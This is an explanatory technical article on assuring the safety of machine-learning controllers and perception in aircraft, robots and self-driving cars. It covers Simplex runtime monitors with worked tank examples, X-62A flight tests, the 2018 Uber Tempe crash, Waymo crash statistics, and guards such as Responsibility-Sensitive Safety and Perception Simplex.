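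Work on level A, the most critical level, is still at the research stage. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after it touches down, in the FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate and propose a safety argument built on much the same three claims that Bloomfield and Rushby require for software. The claim that the system meets its specification is much harder to support here than for ACAS Xu, because nobody can list the right answer for every image a camera might take.

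## A learned controller with a verified backup: the Simplex design

Engineers can rarely check a controller's moment-to-moment commands against a reference answer, because many commands may be acceptable and nobody has listed them all. But they can often measure the machine's physical state, such as the level in a tank or the height of an aircraft, and calculate the worst that could happen next. A guard then only has to check that the machine can still be brought back to safety, not whether the command is a good one.

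The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. Engineers don't trust it, and today it is often a neural network.
- A simple controller serves as the backup. It may be slow or wasteful, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe from a known set of states.
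- A monitor checks the state at regular intervals and switches to the backup before the machine leaves that set.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means checking an untrusted controller while it operates and overriding it when necessary. The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits that system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

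### When to switch

A monitor that waits until the machine reaches a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking system can stop it in time.

Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. When the monitor finds the machine in state x, let R(x) be all the states it could reach before the next check, whatever the learned controller commands. The learned controller may continue only if

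R(x) ⊆ S

Otherwise the monitor hands control to the backup immediately. The handover works because the machine is still in S. If the machine could have left S by now, the monitor would have switched at the previous check. This reasoning requires only that the machine starts in S.

Suppose a learned controller fills a tank whose level must not exceed 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.02 metres per second. The backup closes the inlet valve, which takes 30 seconds, and the monitor checks the level every second.

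1. While the valve closes, the level can rise by 30 × 0.02 = 0.60 m. The backup can therefore save the tank from any level up to 9.40 m.
2. Before the next check, the level can rise by 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 m.
3. To be sure of handing over by 9.40 m, the monitor must switch at 9.40 − 0.02 = 9.38 m.

The calculation assumes that liquid enters at the full rate until the valve is fully closed. If engineers can show that the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the rise during closing is only 0.30 m. The learned controller can then use the tank up to 9.68 m, with no change to the equipment.

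| Tank | Level at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| As described | 9.38 m |
| Ten checks per second | 9.398 m |
| Valve closes in 10 seconds | 9.78 m |
| Flow falls steadily as the valve closes | 9.68 m |
| Level sensor may read up to 5 cm too low | 9.33 m |
| Level may rise by 0.025 m per second | 9.225 m |

Checking ten times as often gains less than 2 centimetres, while a faster valve gains 40 centimetres. The rule covers only overflow, so a tank that could run dry would need a second limit and a different response.

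### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the design to two real machines controlled by neural networks. One is a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motorised arm that must keep moving to hold the rod upright. The other is a small wheeled rover that drives along a corridor.

Each machine has a single computer board. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software, divides the board into two virtual computers, each with its own processor cores and memory. The untrusted side runs the network. The safe side runs the monitor and the backup, reads the sensors they need and controls the motors. The network receives measurements and returns a command, but can't send anything to the motors directly.

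For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated a region around the upright position from which the backup can recover. They combined the two angles and two speeds that describe the pendulum into a single instability index, which is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from swapping back and forth.

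After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again. In 10,000 measurements, the monitor took at most 0.4 microseconds to calculate the index. The network's commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, within the 4-millisecond deadline.

The monitor checks only where the pendulum is now, whereas the full switching rule requires predicting where it could be at the next check. For the tank, the same shortcut would mean switching at 9.40 m instead of 9.38 m, and the level could reach 10.02 m. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out to save computing time and because their region is much smaller than the true one. The problem never arose in their experiments, but that does not prove it can't.

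The rover's monitor uses distances that a lidar measures with laser pulses. As obstacles get closer, it limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, then stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. Nesti and colleagues drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second to check that the distances that trigger these limits left enough room to brake. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a run, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

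They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network requested. The rover began to weave, and the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. The rover reached the end of the 20-metre course without a collision or an emergency stop.

Nesti and colleagues had reduced the safety distances at the sides to avoid needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network's speed commands normally can't exceed 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, so the safety argument for the sides relied on the component that the monitor was supposed to guard against. One successful run doesn't show that the smaller distances are safe at double speed.

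### When the network crashes or answers late

The same separation handles a network that gives no answer. On the pendulum, the monitor checks every 2 milliseconds whether a new command has arrived. If the network has crashed or missed its deadline, the monitor switches to the backup. The backup has its own processor core and reserved memory, so a program that freezes or runs out of control on the network's side can't stop it.

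The switching rule also covers the moments before the monitor detects the crash, because R(x) already includes the effect of every possible command, such as one that keeps a pump at full flow. An availability failure therefore needs no separate calculation if the machine can safely remain under the backup's control.

Nesti and colleagues disturbed the machines or falsified the network's output in their experiments, but they never shut the network down completely. The two sides also share a chip and a power supply, so one electrical fault could disable both. Two separate computers would reduce this risk but take up more space and power. Isolating the two sides takes work even on one board, since the rover's safe side needed two processor cores and the developers had to assign every sensor and network port to one side or the other.

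### Checking the backup plan in operation

Verifying a backup in advance can be difficult, especially for a machine whose motion doesn't follow simple linear equations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their monitor checks a specific list of commands each time, so neither controller has to be correct:

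1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. A second controller, which may also be a neural network, adds commands that should bring the machine to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. A car might pull over and stop.
3. The monitor simulates the whole list. If the machine stays safe throughout, the monitor stores the list and carries out the first command.
4. If the new list is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the list it stored earlier.

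For example, if the tank is at 9.37 m, the list might be "fill for one second, then close the valve". The level would reach at most 9.99 m, so the monitor accepts the list. A second later, the level is 9.39 m and the learned controller's next command is to keep filling. The new list could take the level to 10.01 m, so the monitor rejects it and closes the valve as previously planned.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with a safe list and the monitor accepts only safe lists. The proof is by induction, because the monitor only replaces one safe list with another.

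The method was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. ACAS Xu networks, which advise on one intruder at a time, planned the escape manoeuvres. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, but with the monitor the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft and the monitor, it was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin is enough in a simulation that the monitor can predict exactly, but it would not allow for wind.

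The main drawback is the computation needed during operation. For seven simulated robots, allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took the monitor about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 0.3 seconds between commands. The aircraft need much more computation. The laptop simulated a single F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. If one processor had to simulate all fifteen aircraft, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in those two seconds, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

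When a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft follow their stored commands instead of the learned controller. This is safe, but the system wouldn't be very useful if it happened often. Faster code or more processors would help more checks finish in time.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tried runtime assurance on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

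Their system, called Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly as Simplex does. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Guardrails sets λ by predicting how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup took over now. λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. The backup was a level 180-degree turn.

The aircraft completed all 14 tests without crossing its altitude limits or the boundary of its permitted airspace. But it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its response to commands was more complicated than modelled. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

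These are good results for a difficult task. But even if the tests were independent and typical of real use, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate was below about one in five, with 95 per cent confidence. The pilot was also following a test plan, and a faulty network might produce combinations of commands that nobody thought to try.

AI has flown the same aircraft with an older, simpler safety system. The Air Current reports that "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the AI, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first and "then they slowly get better".

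The trips stayed the same while developers kept changing the AI. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Verifying each new version to the standard of ordinary flight software would have been very slow. But the final backup was a trained pilot, so these flights don't show that an aircraft with nobody on board would be equally safe.

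### Early switching, wrong models and failed sensors

The most common complaint about Simplex is that it wastes performance. Engineers rarely know S exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can verify, and the monitor switches to the backup earlier than necessary. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar loss of performance for a robot arm working near a person. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, every safeguard made the arm safer, but the safeguards sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished the task safely without them. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable.

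One answer is to calculate S more precisely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do most of this work before the robot starts. They calculate safe sets for several backups and many ranges of conditions, and the monitor then combines the sets that apply to the current conditions. On their mobile robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

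Another answer is to return control to the network after a switch, whereas in the traditional design the backup stays in charge permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, and also retrain the network after it has proposed an unsafe command, so that it should trigger the backup less often.

An error in the physical model is more serious than early switching. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real machine departs significantly from its model. If the tank can fill at 0.025 metres per second, a monitor that switches at 9.38 m could let the level reach almost 10.16 m. Engineers can guard against this by allowing for a range of possible behaviour in their calculations, which makes the monitor switch earlier. They can also have the monitor compare its predictions with the measured level. If the level ever rises faster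 than 0.02 metres per second, the model is wrong and the monitor should close the valve immediately.

A failed sensor can make the system unsafe even if the model is perfect. A margin is enough for small errors of known size, but no margin helps if the level sensor sticks at 8 m while the tank overflows. The usual remedy is a second sensor that works differently, such as a float that trips a switch at a fixed height. The rover has no such protection from a faulty lidar, because the network and the monitor both rely on the lidar's distances.

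Adding an independent sensor is much harder when the state includes other people and vehicles. Research designs such as Perception Simplex and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extend the approach to object detection. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models, but warn that perception errors carry over into the system's description of its surroundings.

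## The 2018 Uber crash: perception errors that nothing downstream could detect

A backup controller can prevent a crash only if its monitor has accurate information about the people and vehicles nearby. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what its software did.

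### What the car detected

Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software combined their data into a list of objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

At 9:58 p.m., the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in the right-hand lane of a road with working street lights. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

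| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
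| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary.

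Each new label therefore erased the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. She covered roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or about 5 feet per second. Two positions a second apart would have shown an object moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its label. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, as a cyclist normally would. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

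### The suppressed braking and the operator

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

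After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same two limits. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², more time than the car had left even before the delay. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, or about 27 if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond. But the software was not designed to brake hard when doing so would only make a crash less severe.

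Uber relied on the human operator as the fallback. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. In the remaining-rate formula, this fallback's failure probability p was at least a third on that trip, before allowing for slow reactions.

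In a test four days later, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a person in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing little about the well-known tendency of people to lose concentration when they supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars a few months before the crash and seldom checked the videos of the one who remained.

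The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which used a separate radar and camera. Uber's installation disabled it in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but even a modest chance of braking would have helped. Later designs build on the same idea by giving the guard its own view of the road.

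After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Much of what went wrong was therefore ordinary bad design, which engineers could correct once they found it. The software's changing labels for the pedestrian are harder to fix, because nobody can write down the rule it should have followed to label her correctly.

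### Why nobody can specify a person

Camera images have no table of right answers like the one for ACAS Xu. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. A specification for people would have to define which combinations of pixel values count as a person, including one who is sitting down, wearing a dark coat at night or half hidden behind a bicycle. If engineers had a conventional program that could decide this reliably for every image, they could use it as the perception system instead of a neural network.

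A guard that used the car's own object list would have had the same errors. The list 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash contained a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the guard would have detected no conflict with the planned path. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several proposed safety layers for self-driving cars for this reason.

A conventional program could have detected that the labels kept changing. A label that switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second is a good reason to slow down, and a program can check for this without knowing what the object is. But the check catches only errors that make the label change. If the software consistently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, or never detects her, the list of objects looks normal.

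### Novelty detection

Since engineers can't check whether a label is right, they might at least try to find out when the network is looking at something unfamiliar. A novelty detector does this in three steps:

1. The network turns each image of a known object into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers.
2. The detector records where the representations of each known type lie.
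3. When a new object arrives, the detector measures how far its representation is from the known ones and raises an alarm if the distance is too great.

The method works only if the network represents the new object differently from familiar ones, and training may not have taught it to do so. Suppose developers train a network to tell cars from lorries, and length alone is enough to separate them in the training images. The network may then represent little besides length. If so, a horse-drawn carriage as long as a car would get nearly the same representation as a car, and the detector would not flag it, even though a horse can do things that no car does.

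The National Academies describe this as a general weakness of deep learning. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the detector will miss the difference. Developers therefore train on the most varied data they can get, but they can't guarantee it includes every kind of variation that matters.

The detector's error rate is also hard to measure. Developers can leave some types of object, such as scooters and wheelchairs, out of the training data and count how many the detector flags. The result applies to unfamiliar objects the car meets later only if they resemble the ones left out, which nobody can verify before the car goes into service. Developers also have a strong incentive to train on any unusual object they photograph, after which it is no longer new to the network.

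A correct alarm helps only if the car responds well to it. Uber's "other" label was in effect a crude novelty alarm, and the software produced it 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. Ordinary braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 66 metres, but the software treated the unknown object as stationary and the car kept going. The National Academies recommend slowing down for an object that the car cannot identify, and leaving a very large margin around a novel one that seems able to move. This is sound advice, though a car that slowed for every unidentified object beside the road would make little progress in a city.

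### Two perception systems and the same hard scene

Another approach is to install a second perception system, built by a different team with different training data. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 scenes and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million scenes (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

The calculation goes wrong because some scenes are hard for any system. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is hard, for example because a person is almost invisible against a dark background. The table shows how the chance that both systems fail depends on how often each one fails on the hard scenes. Each system's overall failure rate stays at 10⁻⁴ throughout.

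| Chance that each system fails on a hard scene | Chance that both fail, over all scenes |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (no harder than the rest) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the third row, both systems fail on a quarter of the hard scenes, for a joint failure rate of 0.25 × 10⁻⁴. The easy scenes add almost nothing. The pair is then only four times as reliable as one system alone, instead of 10,000 times, even though the systems share no code, training data or hardware and their errors on a given scene are pure chance. In general, the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across scenes, which measures how far the same scenes are difficult for both systems.

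The 2023 accident in San Francisco involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is an example of such a scene. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The car then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions but very dangerous when someone is under the car, and dragged her about 20 feet.

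Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Two teams working separately could easily both have left out that case. The accident illustrates a kind of event against which independent development gives little protection, though it is not evidence that two perception systems failed together. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers seem to keep finding new cases like this.

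A second system is still worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, and that engineers can gather enough evidence for modest confidence in the systems' independence. But showing the full 10⁻⁸ directly would take about 300 million representative scenes without a joint failure.

Engineers also have to decide what the car does when its systems disagree. A car that brakes whenever either system reports a person will respond to the false alarms of both, while one that waits for both to agree will miss anyone that either system misses. Uber's software combined its sensors with a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby blame this scheme for much of the flickering. Developers now use better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to provide assurance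 for them.

### What a bound on perception error assumes

If nobody can check each output, engineers might still be able to limit how often the outputs are wrong. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error rate of a network N as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here x is an input, such as an image, and f(x) is the correct answer. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. The operating profile, O(x), is the probability of meeting that input in service. For a fixed operating profile, G is the chance of failure on a random demand, a measure that safety engineers already use for conventional protection systems.

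Bounding G requires assumptions about both f and O. Nobody can write f as a formula, so testers rely on human-labeled images. If people disagree about a blurred shape at the edge of the road, training cannot remove the resulting error.

Errors in O can be just as serious. Suppose a network meets three types of scene:

- Daytime streets make up 90 per cent of scenes, and the network is wrong in 1 of 10,000.
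- Ordinary night streets make up 9.9 per cent, and it is wrong in 1 of 1,000.
- People crossing away from a crosswalk at night make up 0.1 per cent, and it is wrong in 1 of 10.

The overall error rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the car moves to a district where the last type makes up 1 per cent of scenes, with correspondingly fewer ordinary night streets, the rate rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The network is the same, but a bound based on the first district is now too low by a factor of about four.

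Formal proofs do not depend on the operating profile because they cover every input in a defined region, as they do for ACAS Xu. For images, the region is usually all small changes to one picture. The proof establishes that none of these changes alters the label, but it assumes that the original label was right. A network that labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, and still does so after any small change, would pass. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby found that such proofs worked only for fairly simple systems and not for the object detector of a self-driving car. The National Academies (2025) report that, without proofs, even the best networks get little more than 70 per cent of images right on one well-known benchmark when an attacker can make small changes to them.

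Researchers have also verified some narrower properties of perception, such as the detection of lane markings. These results are more useful, since a car needs to know where its lane is. But engineers can also find lanes without machine learning, so the results are only weak evidence that pedestrian detection can be verified.

A third kind of bound uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. For example, the network might output a set of places where a pedestrian could be heading, and developers adjust the size of the set until it contains the true destination 99 per cent of the time. The National Academies consider this adjustment, called calibration, necessary for safe decisions, and note that it takes comparatively little data. However, the data must closely match what the car will encounter in service. If the car passes 1,000 pedestrians a day, about ten will still head somewhere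 outside their predicted sets, so the planner needs a safety margin for them too.

### Waymo's record on the road

The most direct evidence comes from driverless cars already on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities. The comparison excludes freeways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

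| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

These figures amount to 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The company produced them itself, but independent researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's researchers found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. They still considered the federal crash data too poor for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet, partly because companies don't have to disclose their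 mileage.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the US average of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that their rate was below about 11 per billion miles, which is roughly the human average. One fatal crash raises that limit to about 17, and Understanding AI reports at least one. In that crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. The crash is included in these statistics regardless of fault, though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

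Crash figures also measure the performance of the whole car, not just its perception. Cautious driving can make up for a late detection, and a missed pedestrian who steps back in time does not appear in the statistics. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo car that hit a person and might have been partly to blame. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before striking a child near a school.

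This is strong evidence that serious perception failures are rare where Waymo operates. It is weaker evidence about a new city or a new version of the software, because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases to get enough data. To show a rate below one fatal crash per billion miles, a tenth of the human average, a fleet would need to drive about three billion miles without a fatal crash. At the 17 million miles a month that Waymo averaged in the first half of 2026, this would take nearly 15 years.

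## Guards for self-driving cars and the hazards they cover

Developers who can't wait 15 years for crash statistics can add guards that stop a self-driving car from acting on some of the AI's mistakes. Some guards check the car's next movement, and others look for obstacles the AI has missed. Neither kind covers every way a car can cause harm, and each new guard may make the car brake for no reason.

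### Checking the planned movement

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

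For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

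If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s².

1. While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop.
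3. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.
4. The rear car must therefore start at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m behind.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. In traffic, the guard calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest.

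The distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 12.8 m. If it has to allow for a front car that stops instantly, it needs 65.4 m. Such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set reasonable values.

RSS applies to road users that the car observes and, within limits, to any that might be hidden, such as a child behind a parked car. It has no rule for a road user in plain view that the AI has missed. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. With u = 0, the formula gives 65.4 m, so the guard brakes the car at that distance and the car stops in time. If the lorry is missing from the car's list of objects, the guard cannot apply the formula to it, and the car drives on at 20 m/s.

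Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with missed objects separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. They expect about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of one death per billion hours. This estimate looks optimistic because the same scenes tend to be hard for different perception systems.

There is some evidence of this weakness in a real driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) looked for cases in which OpenPilot combined its sensor data wrongly. OpenPilot's forward collision warning was on throughout, but it didn't react to any of the errors the study found.

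Checking planned movements still helps against bad planning. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a fallback layer that replaces any path that would, for example, leave the road or touch the predicted position of another road user. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but it also made the car more hesitant, increasing passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent.

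### Where the guard gets its information

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven designs for a car whose perception and planning both use AI. They see no basis for strong assurance if the car has no guard. Adding a verifiable check such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't change this if the check uses the AI's own list of objects, because engineers can't verify that list.

A developer could give the check a separate AI perception system with its own list. Bloomfield and Rushby expect some benefit from this, but they still consider the design impossible to assure unless the car compares the two lists. If the car instead combines the outputs of different perception systems into a single list, they call the design weakly assurable, because the systems will probably make some different mistakes, though nobody can show how many.

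The three designs judged fully assurable all have a backup guard built without AI, such as a simple obstacle detector connected to the brakes. Engineers can assure this guard by conventional methods, whatever the AI does, but its hard braking remains a drawback.

The other safeguards can make those interventions rarer. Suppose the AI's mistakes would trigger the backup once every 1,000 hours. If a check on the planned movement catches 99 per cent of these mistakes first, the backup brakes only once every 100,000 hours. The check needs only modest assurance, because the backup is still there when the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby's most complete design therefore includes combined perception, a check on planned movement and a conventional backup.

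"Assurable" here describes only what the backup can do. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers of a self-driving car would need to carefully justify their claims about which hazards the backup covers and whether its interventions are acceptable.

### An obstacle detector that engineers can verify

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed a backup of this kind in *Perception Simplex* and limited its task to what is needed to avoid a collision. The guard has to detect which parts of the road are occupied, but it doesn't have to identify the obstacle as a person, a car or a fallen mattress. It can safely underestimate the distance to an obstacle, since the car will only brake too early. Overestimates are dangerous, so engineers need a firm limit on them.

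The detector uses a lidar, which sends out laser beams at several vertical angles. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit the ground at different distances, and a line between the points where they hit is level. If one beam hits an obstacle instead, the line tilts upwards. The detector reports an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Because this is ordinary geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to be certain of finding it at a given distance. The required height rises with distance, roughly in a straight line. The guard then works as follows:

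1. It makes its own list of obstacles from the lidar data.
2. It looks for each of them in the AI's list.
3. If the AI has missed one, the guard works out whether the car could hit it before stopping.
4. If so, the guard applies the brakes. Otherwise, the AI keeps control.

The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If D is the available stopping distance, b the braking and L the delay before braking starts, the highest safe speed is

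v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a braking deceleration of b = 7.5 m/s² and a delay of L = 0.01 seconds, which gave a speed limit of 17.7 m/s, or about 40 miles per hour. At that speed the car needs 21 metres to stop, much less than the simulated lidar's range of 100 metres. But at longer distances the detector isn't guaranteed to find an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the height they used for the back of a car. A lidar with more beams would raise the limit.

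The delay of 0.01 seconds is too short, since the guard's two software modules took up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s. Bad weather lowers it much more. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The same car would have to slow to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s (a jogging pace) in dense fog.

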